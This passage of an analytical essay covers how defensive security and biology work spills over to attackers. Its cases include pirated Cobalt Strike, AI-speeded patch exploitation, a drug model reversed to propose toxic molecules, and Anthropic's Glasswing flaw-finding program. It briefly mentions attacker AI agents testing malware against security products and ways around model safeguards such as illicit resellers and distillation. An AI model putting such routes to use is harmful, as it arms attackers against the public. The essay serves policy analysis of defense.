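| Cards lost, stolen or intercepted in the mail | 187 | 64 | 61 | 101 |
| Identity theft | 37 | 47 | 23 | 47 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 505 | 610 | 341 | 671 |

Counterfeit fraud rose at first. The new cards still had magnetic strips, so criminals copied them and used the duplicates in countries where shops had no chip terminals. Losses abroad on British cards rose from £93 million in 2004 to £230 million in 2008. These losses fell as more countries adopted chips and banks got better at spotting suspicious foreign purchases. By 2018 counterfeit losses were 87 percent below their 2004 level.

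A chip gives no protection when a customer types the card number into a website, and losses from remote purchases more than tripled between 2004 and 2018. Some of that increase probably came from criminals switching from other card fraud. But online shopping also grew from about 3 percent of British retail sales in 2006 to 18 percent in 2018, so remote fraud would have risen anyway. Researchers can't separate the two causes as clearly as in the Dutch car study, because British banks replaced nearly all their cards within a few years, leaving no comparable group without chips.

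Total losses fell by a third between 2004 and 2011, then rose well above their 2004 level. After inflation, the 2018 total was about the same as in 2004. People were spending far more on their cards by then, so losses per £100 spent were lower, at about 8 pence in 2018 compared with about 12 pence in 2008. Chips nearly ended one crime and made card payments safer, but they did not produce a lasting fall in total losses.

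According to the consumer group Which?, one-time passcodes deterred criminals from making fraudulent remote purchases only briefly. The number of cases rose 13 percent in 2025 to a record 3.2 million. Computer Weekly reports that losses rose more slowly, by 3 percent to £423.5 million. That is about £130 per case. Criminals also avoid card security by tricking people into sending them money, and this kind of fraud rose 19 percent in the same year.

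### Why these defenses worked

The immobilizer and the chip came built into the product, so owners had to do almost nothing to get the protection. The Hyundai and Kia upgrade stalled because it still had to be deployed. In 1999, the Netherlands applied the same approach to housing by requiring burglary-proof windows and doors in new homes. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-In Security Reduce Crime?*, found that the rule cut the annual burglary rate in those homes from 1.1 to 0.8 percent. Governments could put similar requirements on software makers.

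A built-in defense has to be cheap because most people who pay for it never need it. Only one in 34 Dutch immobilizers prevented a theft. A built-in defense also spreads only as fast as people replace the product. Banks reissue cards every few years, but the share of Dutch cars with immobilizers didn't approach 90 percent until about 2010, roughly when thieves were learning to defeat them.

The attackers mattered as much as the technology. Most car thieves had little money and relied on one familiar method, and many gave up when it stopped working, but organized gangs did not. The Hyundai and Kia thefts are the more worrying precedent for AI, because a weakness that few people had exploited became a national problem once it was easy to learn how. Murphy and Stone expect AI to cause a similar problem for companies that run old software.

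Good evidence about car theft exists partly by luck, because carmakers introduced immobilizers in different years and the registry recorded thefts of protected and unprotected cars equally carefully. A funder of AI defenses could create these conditions deliberately by introducing a tool to some hospitals or banks before others and counting attacks on all of them.

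## How defensive work ends up helping attackers

A thief learns almost nothing from an immobilizer about stealing other cars. Defensive work in computing and biology often helps attackers more, because defenders study how attacks work, build tools that imitate them and keep dangerous materials for tests. In the example with 100 software flaws, a defensive program did more harm than good once this dual-use spillover passed a certain level. The spillover can reach attackers through security tools, published fixes, scientific knowledge, and the people and materials inside defensive laboratories.

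### Security tools in criminal hands

Companies hire testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program from 2012, lets these testers act like real intruders. Once an employee opens the wrong email attachment, the tester can explore the network and control machines remotely. Criminals have pirated older versions of the program to do the same. Microsoft reports that attackers used a pirated copy in 2021 against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80 percent of the IT system. Over two years, hackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

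In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, a health-sector security group and Fortra, the owner of Cobalt Strike, to act against the servers used in these attacks. In July 2024 an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of those addresses later went offline. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, Fortra counted 80 percent fewer unauthorized copies in use after two years.

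Fortra has an interest in a good result, but independent data gives it some support. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw Cobalt Strike in more than a quarter of its investigations in 2021 and in 2 percent in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Some of that fall may have come before the crackdown, which started in 2023.

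Server counts are less encouraging. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* still found Cobalt Strike on about half of the servers it detected running tools of this kind. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* tracked it at more than 6,000 internet addresses in 2025, many more than any rival. These counts may include some servers run by legitimate testers, and they don't show how many victims each server had.

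The crackdown probably made pirated copies much harder to use, but there is little evidence that it reduced break-ins overall. Recorded Future found competing tools becoming more common, and Bridewell names Sliver as the main alternative. Sliver is free and open source, so no owner can refuse a license or go to court over piracy. Some criminals may also have moved to tools that defenders watch less closely. A company that sells attack tools to testers can limit criminal use of them most easily by vetting buyers from the start, because removing copies later took a court order and police in several countries.

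Attackers can also use defensive products to test their attacks. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers had AI agents collect new techniques from security research, test malicious code against different security products, and report what had worked.

### What a patch gives away

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then look for machines that still run the old version. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, found that AI can now do in hours the analysis that used to take experts weeks, although attackers must still find targets and avoid detection.

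Attackers can exploit a disclosed flaw long before most organizations patch it. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that one attacker built a working attack on a critical flaw nine hours after its disclosure. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in Verizon's latest survey of breaches, up from 32 the year before.

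Releasing a patch can increase total harm if owners install it slowly. Suppose harm is proportional to the number of groups that can exploit a flaw multiplied by the share of machines still vulnerable. Before the patch, one group knows about the flaw and every machine is vulnerable. If the patch lets 20 groups exploit the flaw, total harm falls below its old level only once more than 95 percent of machines have the patch (20 × 0.05 = 1). With *k* groups, the break-even share is 1 − 1/*k*. Owners who install the patch immediately are protected from this flaw, but those who delay face 20 groups instead of one.

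Withholding the patch would usually be worse, since every machine would stay vulnerable to whoever found the flaw next. Software makers can instead shorten the time between revealing a fix and getting it onto users' machines. The Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied were visible in the browser's public source code for a median of 19 days before users received them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since moved its small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one.

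In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher reports Mandiant's estimate that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −7 days in 2025, which means that attacks came before the patch on average. An attack that comes before a patch can't have made use of it, so the negative mean isn't evidence that attackers now turn patches into attacks faster. A few long-running secret attacks can also pull the mean below zero. If attackers exploit three flaws 10, 20 and 30 days after the patch and a fourth 100 days before it, the mean is −10 days.

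Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, which uses data from the security firm VulnCheck, reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, in line with earlier years, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45 percent in six months. Attackers were using 23 percent of exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29 percent.

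The dates behind such figures are often missing or inaccurate. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 15.7 percent. Most of the exploitation dates were the dates when a catalog listed the flaw, which may be years after the first attack. In an early version of their data, 40 percent of the exploitation dates were the dates when someone published attack code. The figures support the claim that slow patchers are in danger, but they can't show precisely how much of the danger comes from the patch.

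### Mousepox and bird flu

Biologists face a harder version of this problem, because they may publish a weakness years before anyone has a remedy. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues by making mice infertile reported an unexpected result. Their altered version of the mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox that does not make people ill, killed naturally resistant mice and about half of the vaccinated mice.

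Although the project was meant to control pests, the debate over publishing it was about defense. Supporters of publication said that earlier research already pointed toward the result and that smallpox planners needed the warning. Critics thought the paper gave attackers an idea for getting around a vaccine without giving defenders a countermeasure. A committee of the US National Research Council later proposed that experts review several kinds of experiments in advance, including any that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective.

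A fiercer dispute followed ten years later over H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials.

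In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two flu papers without the methods. Flu researchers paused this work the next month. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, most of the experts favored full publication, partly because nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to people who needed them. The board then reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year.

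A list of worrying mutations helps only if laboratories near an outbreak sequence viruses quickly and officials act on what they find, and critics doubted that either would happen. They also feared that the virus could escape from a laboratory by accident, a risk that editing the papers would not have reduced. There is no public evidence that an attacker has used the bird flu or mousepox papers, but this is only weak reassurance because such attacks are so rare.

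### A drug model turned toward poison

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed how easily someone could reverse a safety tool. The company's AI program for designing drugs normally penalized molecules that a model predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers made the program reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and unfamiliar molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic.

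The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Some of the predictions were probably wrong, and an attacker would still have to obtain controlled ingredients, produce the chemical without being poisoned and find a way to spread it. Known nerve agents are already lethal enough for most attackers, so new candidates matter mainly if they evade controls or detectors. The demonstration is evidence that designing toxic molecules has become easy, but it is weaker evidence that chemical attacks have become easy.

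Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to analyze such cases. They list six factors that influence whether an AI system mostly helps or harms society:

- what the system is capable of
- who can access it
- how easily others can adapt it
- how it spreads
- what safeguards it has
- the political and regulatory setting

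The factors interact. Tight control of access can limit the misuse of even a very capable system, while safeguards are easier to remove from a system that is easy to modify. Urbina's program was highly adaptable because changing its goal was enough to repurpose it, so its main protection was that few outsiders could use it. Access to Cobalt Strike was also restricted, but pirates got around the restriction. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the factors still need measurable indicators. For now, the factors can help a funder notice a risk, but not calculate whether a project is worth it.

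### The anthrax letters

Defensive work can help attackers even when nothing is published. In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. The Justice Department suggested as a motive that he was worried about the future of his vaccine program and that an attack would revive interest in it. If the FBI and the Justice Department are right, the defensive program gave the attacker his material, his skill and part of his motive.

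The scientific evidence was weaker than the government had claimed. Investigators had found that spores from the letters shared several rare mutations with spores in a flask Ivins kept. In 2011 a National Research Council committee agreed that the match was consistent with the flask being the source, but said it was not proof, because the same mutations might have arisen separately. It concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

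The committee confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories used in vaccine research. The evidence that the anthrax came from a research laboratory is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to a particular flask or man.

The United States greatly increased biodefense spending in response to the 2001 anthrax letters, and more people began to work with dangerous microbes. If each person with access had a one-in-a-million chance per year of misusing the microbes, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 0.01 percent with 100 people and about 1 percent with 10,000. Nobody knows the true rate, and vetting or a rule against working alone could lower it. Keeping an inventory helps less than it does with uranium, because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more.

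### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, developed a framework for deciding whether publishing a piece of research will reduce or increase misuse. How much attackers and defenders each gain depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Defenders' gain also depends on how many people will work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

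Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to most help attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. The invented figures below illustrate the idea, assuming that anyone who can discover the result can also use it.

| Attacker | Chance of being able to use the result | Chance of finding it without the publication | Increase due to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
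| Amateur | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| Capable criminal group | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Leading state program | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

What researchers publish affects who can use it. Ready-made code helps amateurs most, while a scientific insight is useful mainly to people with the skills to build on it. Researchers can therefore release a defensive tool but withhold the attack code, or share details only with trusted colleagues. The board that reviewed the bird flu studies wanted something similar, but no system existed for sharing the details.

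The framework helps explain why software and biology have different customs about publishing dangerous findings. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to millions of machines over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Publishing it after warning the software maker therefore tends to favor defenders. In biology, knowing how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't produce a vaccine, and decades of research have not produced one for HIV. Even a successful vaccine reaches people far more slowly than a patch reaches computers.

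But the risk of publishing a weakness varies within fields as well as between them. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, but the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. A flaw in a hospital scanner that nobody can update is similarly hard to fix, unlike one in a web browser. By the same reasoning, research on a disease is safer to publish if doctors already have an effective treatment.

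Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do net harm more often than publishing computer security research, because misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Their confidence that publication helps defenders in software now looks a little dated, because they wrote when scarce experts usually needed weeks to turn a patch into an attack. If it takes nine hours, publication favors defenders only where updates install automatically and almost as fast.

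### Whether attackers would have got there anyway

People who defend openness often reply that attackers would soon have had the same knowledge, so secrecy only handicaps defenders. Sometimes they are clearly right. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the groups that distribute the Linux operating system to keep a flaw secret for five days so that they could prepare patches. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

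The best evidence on the other side is a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarize. It used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. So a few attackers already knew about the flaws, but most of those who later exploited them apparently did not. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant saw a similar pattern on a smaller scale in 2025, when at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch and three more did so afterward.

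Whether attackers would have developed the same capabilities without defensive work depends on the attackers and the time frame. Two teams produced airborne bird flu at about the same time, which suggests that other leading laboratories could have done it too, but not that a terrorist group could. Urbina's case better supports the argument that attackers didn't need the defensive work, because chemists could build similar programs from public data and open-source software. Criminals could probably have built their own equivalent of Cobalt Strike, but pirated copies saved them years of development.

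Shevlane and Dafoe reject one version of the argument, in which a researcher publishes because a rival soon will. If everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes, so they want researchers to ask which rule the whole field should follow. This principle works well for journals and funders, who can set rules for many people. It is less helpful to a researcher whose rivals have already decided to publish, because staying silent may then achieve little.

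If secrecy only delays attackers, its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* argues for building resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, because safeguards will fail to prevent some incidents. Many resilience measures also give attackers little help. For example, a hospital's ability to restore its records from a backup doesn't make it easier for anyone to break in. But attackers adapt. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs now target backups, so hospitals need copies that intruders can't reach.

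### What would measure net spillover

Net spillover is the harm defensive work makes possible minus the harm it prevents. Measuring it requires evidence that attackers used the work, an estimate of what they would have done without it, and a measure of the defenders' gain in the same units as the harm. Investigators can often show that attackers used the work, for instance by finding Cobalt Strike on a victim's network, but they can seldom tell what the intruder would have used instead.

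Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, comes closest to measuring all three for one channel. Anthropic had given 13 large American organizations early access to Claude Mythos, while its rules barred Chinese firms. Mosk compared the two groups before and after the launch and found that disclosures of flaws by firms with access more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 470 a month. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4 percent of these firms' published flaws within a month of disclosure. At that rate, the extra disclosures would have produced six or seven more exploited flaws each month, but Mosk found no increase in the number exploited.

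This is good news about large software makers' disclosure of flaws, at least over a few months. Mosk could see when the makers released fixes but not whether users installed them. The Chinese firms were also smaller and followed different disclosure rules, though a comparison with large firms elsewhere gave similar results. Attackers did not have the model during the study, so the result may not hold once they have one as good.

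There is little comparable evidence for the other channels. Attackers hide their methods, security companies count different things, and GAO reports that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing what generative AI can do for attack or defense. There are very few biological attacks to study, and governments keep much of what they know about them secret.

Software makers could produce better evidence by releasing patches as usual but choosing at random how long to hold back technical details that customers don't need. Researchers would then count attacks on decoy machines, which record when an attack arrives rather than when a catalog lists it. A study of a police crackdown on a security tool should count break-ins that used any rival tool as well as those that used the targeted one. Biologists could adapt the trials that Moulange proposed for AI tools by comparing how well scientists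 with and without a paper do on a harmless task that needs the same skills as a harmful one.

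## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

Mosk found that early access to Claude Mythos helped large American software makers disclose more flaws, but disclosure alone does not protect users. Someone has to find the flaw, check that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, write and test a patch, release it, and get users to install it. AI has made finding flaws very easy. It has reduced the work of checking and patching much less, and it has done little so far to speed up installation.

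### Where AI has cut the cost

Tyler Nighswander of the security company Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that AI now does in hours the security assessments that used to take several people six months. Theori sells such assessments, but people who receive the results also report a big change. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program with over twenty billion installations on phones, cars, servers and other devices. He wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools are significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyzer.

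AI has made checking a suspected flaw only partly easier. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher builds a small test that triggers it. Stenberg says on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that this used to be complicated and now takes a prompt or two. But AI models, like people, are still bad at telling a security flaw from an ordinary bug, and they write reports hundreds of lines long that a maintainer has to read. They can also draft patches, and some are almost exactly right, but more often a person has to work out the fix.

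Making flaws easier to find can slow repairs. Suppose a project's maintainers have 100 hours a month, and need one hour to assess a report and four hours to fix a flaw. If they receive 20 reports of real flaws, they can assess and fix them all. If they receive 60 and assess every one, they have 40 hours left and fix ten. With 100 reports, they fix none. Sensible maintainers would start fixing the worst flaws before assessing every report, but extra searching can still lower the share of known flaws that they fix. The zero-day formula does not include this effect.

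AI also helps catch flaws before they reach users. The curl project has AI tools review proposed changes to its code, and Stenberg says it would merge more bugs without them. Preventing new flaws may matter more in the long run than finding old ones, since defenders can't catch up if new flaws appear faster than they fix the old ones.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US government paid for an early test of whether AI could do most of this work by itself. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. The prize pot was $30.5 million, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

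Each finalist had built a system to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw only two, because a patch saves developers more time. The organizers also took points away from teams that made too many wrong submissions.

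The organizers planted 63 flaws in the programs so they could check the answers. Together the teams found 54 and patched 43, or 68 percent of the total, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. In the final, teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The winner, Team Atlanta, received $4 million.

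DARPA's figure of about $152 per task counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof that a flaw exists or a correct verdict on somebody else's report, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, so it is not the price of a repaired flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. One team working alone might have spent less per flaw, since the teams often solved the same problems. Neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes salaries or prizes.

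Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues tested them with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it breaks, and fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63. But six of the seven AI systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Fuzzing often missed these because triggering them required an input in a complicated format.

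The patches were less reliable than the count suggests. About 16 percent of the winning system's patches were wrong, as were about 21 percent of the runner-up's. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, did worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the same flaws. Experts rejected 38 percent of its patches that had passed automatic tests. One patch in the study stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors. Others limited how many times an endless loop could run without fixing its cause. A maintainer who installs such a patch may believe the flaw is gone.

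The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 just after the final, Zhang and colleagues counted 25, with patches for 12, and Woeste reports 27 that engineers could reproduce. Some of these didn't matter much. The maintainers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, warn developers that a document can cause any kind of error, so they don't treat such errors as security flaws.

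### What became of the tools

The finalists released their systems for anyone to use, but volunteers could not easily run them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the teams had built them for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per program, whereas a small project needs something cheap that runs on one machine. One answer is OSS-CRS, a common framework for running and combining such systems. The Open Source Security Foundation took it over in April 2026, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026).

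DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain has found 62 flaws since the final, and maintainers have patched 36 of them. Team Atlanta has found 25, of which maintainers have fixed nine and are working on eight more.

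Companies that run power, water or hospitals have been slower to take part. Nighswander said Theori had agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organizations. Some companies did not see how the tools would work on their equipment, and others wanted help but could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with the US health department, looking for flaws in medical devices.

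The challenge produced a working defense, which is the first of the five steps from funding to reduced harm. It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway, because AI companies had similar or better tools within a year. The public money probably made its most lasting difference by keeping the tools open and paying people to check results, which volunteers rarely have time to do.

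### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software, through a program called Project Glasswing, but would not yet release it to the public. The program began with twelve partners, and about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

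Anthropic separately used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. One flaw it found in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The library's maintainers have patched it. But Anthropic was already finding flaws much faster than others could repair them, and some maintainers asked it to slow down.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It blocked security work that could help attackers as well as defenders, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

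The table below covers only Anthropic's scanning of open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the updated dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and its public ledger.

| Count | May 22 | November 2 | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
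| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | Everything the models flagged, before anyone checked it |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | Includes 3,225 in November that no outside firm had checked |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 | The project has released a fix, which users may not have installed |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | Not available | 217 | Entries with this label in Anthropic's public list of findings |

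Maintainers had patched 6 percent of the reported flaws in May and 12 percent in November. The rate doubled, yet the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic sent roughly 650 reports a month over this period, and maintainers released about 100 patches a month. At that pace, clearing the existing reports would take almost four years even if no more arrived. (This overstates the backlog of real danger, because some reports describe bugs that maintainers will reasonably decide not to treat as security flaws.)

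Delays also occur before Anthropic reports a flaw. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws by November. They judged 94 percent of the reviewed candidates valid, but Anthropic says it has yet to report many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

### Fixed, patched or neither

The smallest number in the table, 0.6 percent, became the best known. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divided the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings and said the result looked like "a staggering failure". It also found that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September 8, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings.

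The comparison is unfair to maintainers in one respect, because they cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. A better measure of their work is the ratio of patches to reports, which is 629 to 5,087, or about 12%. VulnCheck's figure is more useful as a warning that a large number of findings is a poor measure of how much safer the public's software is.

The difference between the 629 patches and 217 fixes in the same company's records is harder to explain. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream" as a patch that landed after the report was sent, but doesn't define the ledger's "fixed". The ledger reveals details of a finding only in stages, so its labels may lag behind the dashboard. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalog of known flaws to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low, though an entry doesn't prove that a flaw has a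 patch.

VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker. It took the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that others were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. It marks findings that repeat an already known issue as withdrawn, and there were only 419 withdrawals of all kinds.

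Both companies have a commercial interest in these numbers. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic sells models and a scanning service that finds them. Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims in the ledger, but not the most important ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that Anthropic would not release enough detail and that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

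The 629 and 217 figures exclude flaws that Glasswing partners fixed in their private software. Those repairs may be the larger part of the benefit, because a company can tell its own engineers to fix its own code. Business customers of Anthropic's scanning service patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model than Mythos. That is far more than the 97 open-source patches, though Anthropic reports the figure itself and doesn't say how serious the flaws were. Funding for defense probably achieves more where the organization that finds a flaw can also repair it.

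FuzzingBrain's 58 percent and Team Atlanta's 36 percent are also well above Glasswing's 12 percent. Those teams reported dozens of flaws rather than thousands, so they could spend more time with each project. The comparison is imperfect because the projects, the severity of the flaws and the time available for repairs all differ.

### The curl project

Stenberg has said publicly that Linux Foundation representatives offered him access to Mythos for curl through Glasswing. He said he signed a contract and waited for weeks, and someone else eventually ran the scan for him.

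The report in May listed five "confirmed" security flaws in 178,000 lines of code. After several hours' work, curl's security team confirmed only one, which was of low severity. It judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. This was a hard test, though, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer easy flaws to find.

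Other researchers kept sending reports, and the volunteers and staff who maintain curl became exhausted. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) wrote that they were immediately able to work on features and documentation again. He thought attackers had probably gained nothing from the break, but said nobody could know yet.

In October curl released fixes for 22 flaws at once. One of them, among the worst in curl for years, could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though a successful attack would have been very difficult. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's new OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects that ask for it. Either the May scan missed this flaw or curl's developers introduced it later. Either way, a clean result from a good model did not mean that few flaws were left.

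Curl then enrolled in OSS Scanner, and on November 5 it received 45 reports in one email. Its maintainers confirmed five as security flaws, all of low severity. They judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The change proposed in the remaining report would have created the flaw it was meant to fix.

Of the 45 reports, 41 described something worth fixing, but only 11 percent described a security flaw. This may help explain why maintainers are unimpressed even though outside firms find that 94 percent of Anthropic's findings are valid. The firms check whether a problem is real, whereas maintainers also consider whether anyone would ever run into it. Curl's result is probably worse than average, because the project is unusually well tested and had just raised its threshold for calling something a security flaw.

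Stenberg thinks maintainers can't ignore AI reports, since the good ones describe flaws that attackers could find too. By his count in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026. Since late October the project has discussed minor flaws in public so that more people can help. This also lets attackers see those flaws earlier, but Stenberg saw no way to avoid it and keeps serious flaws private.

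### How long a head start lasts

Glasswing is the largest trial so far of differential access, in which defenders get a capability first. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes three versions in *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*. IAPS says a developer should promote low-risk capabilities to everyone. It should control who gets medium-risk ones and give priority to important defenders. It should deny access by default to the most dangerous capabilities, those comparable to a state's hackers', and make exceptions only for selected defenders.

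Anthropic has used all three methods. It began with denial by default, then released Fable 5 to everyone with its security abilities limited. It also runs a managed program for security professionals whose identity and purpose it has verified. In August it added a fourth method, sharing the model's output without sharing the model itself. A company can have Mythos 5 scan its code and suggest patches, but can't ask it to write an attack.

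IAPS also wants developers to choose defenders based on how important they are and how well they can use the capability. This is hard because the two criteria can conflict. Few programs are more important than curl, but its maintainers were held back more by a lack of time than by the lack of a model.

Defenders' head start ends when attackers get equally capable AI. Attackers might use a rival company's model or break the safeguards on a public one, and criminals can buy access to models from illegal resellers. Attackers might also wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones, but developers can narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

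The shortest plausible estimate of Glasswing's lead is 63 days, from April 7 to the release of Fable 5 on June 9. The real lead was probably longer, because Fable 5 came with safeguards. In late August Anthropic still restricted direct access to Mythos 5, presumably because it thought a lead remained. A reasonable guess is that criminals who depend on open-weight models are four months to a year behind. A foreign intelligence service that can steal a model or build its own may be only weeks behind. Defenders had a much smaller lead in finding easy flaws than in the hardest work, because DARPA's finalists and others had been using capable tools before Mythos existed.

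Whether the estimated lead is long enough to help depends on how long repairs take. Anthropic says that the serious flaws Mythos finds take two weeks to patch on average, and the median organization in Verizon's survey then took 43 days to install a patch fully. Together that is 57 days, so an owner who starts on the first day could benefit even from the shortest estimated lead, two months. But seven months after the launch, seven in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no patch. For those projects, even a year may be too short unless somebody pays for more maintainers.

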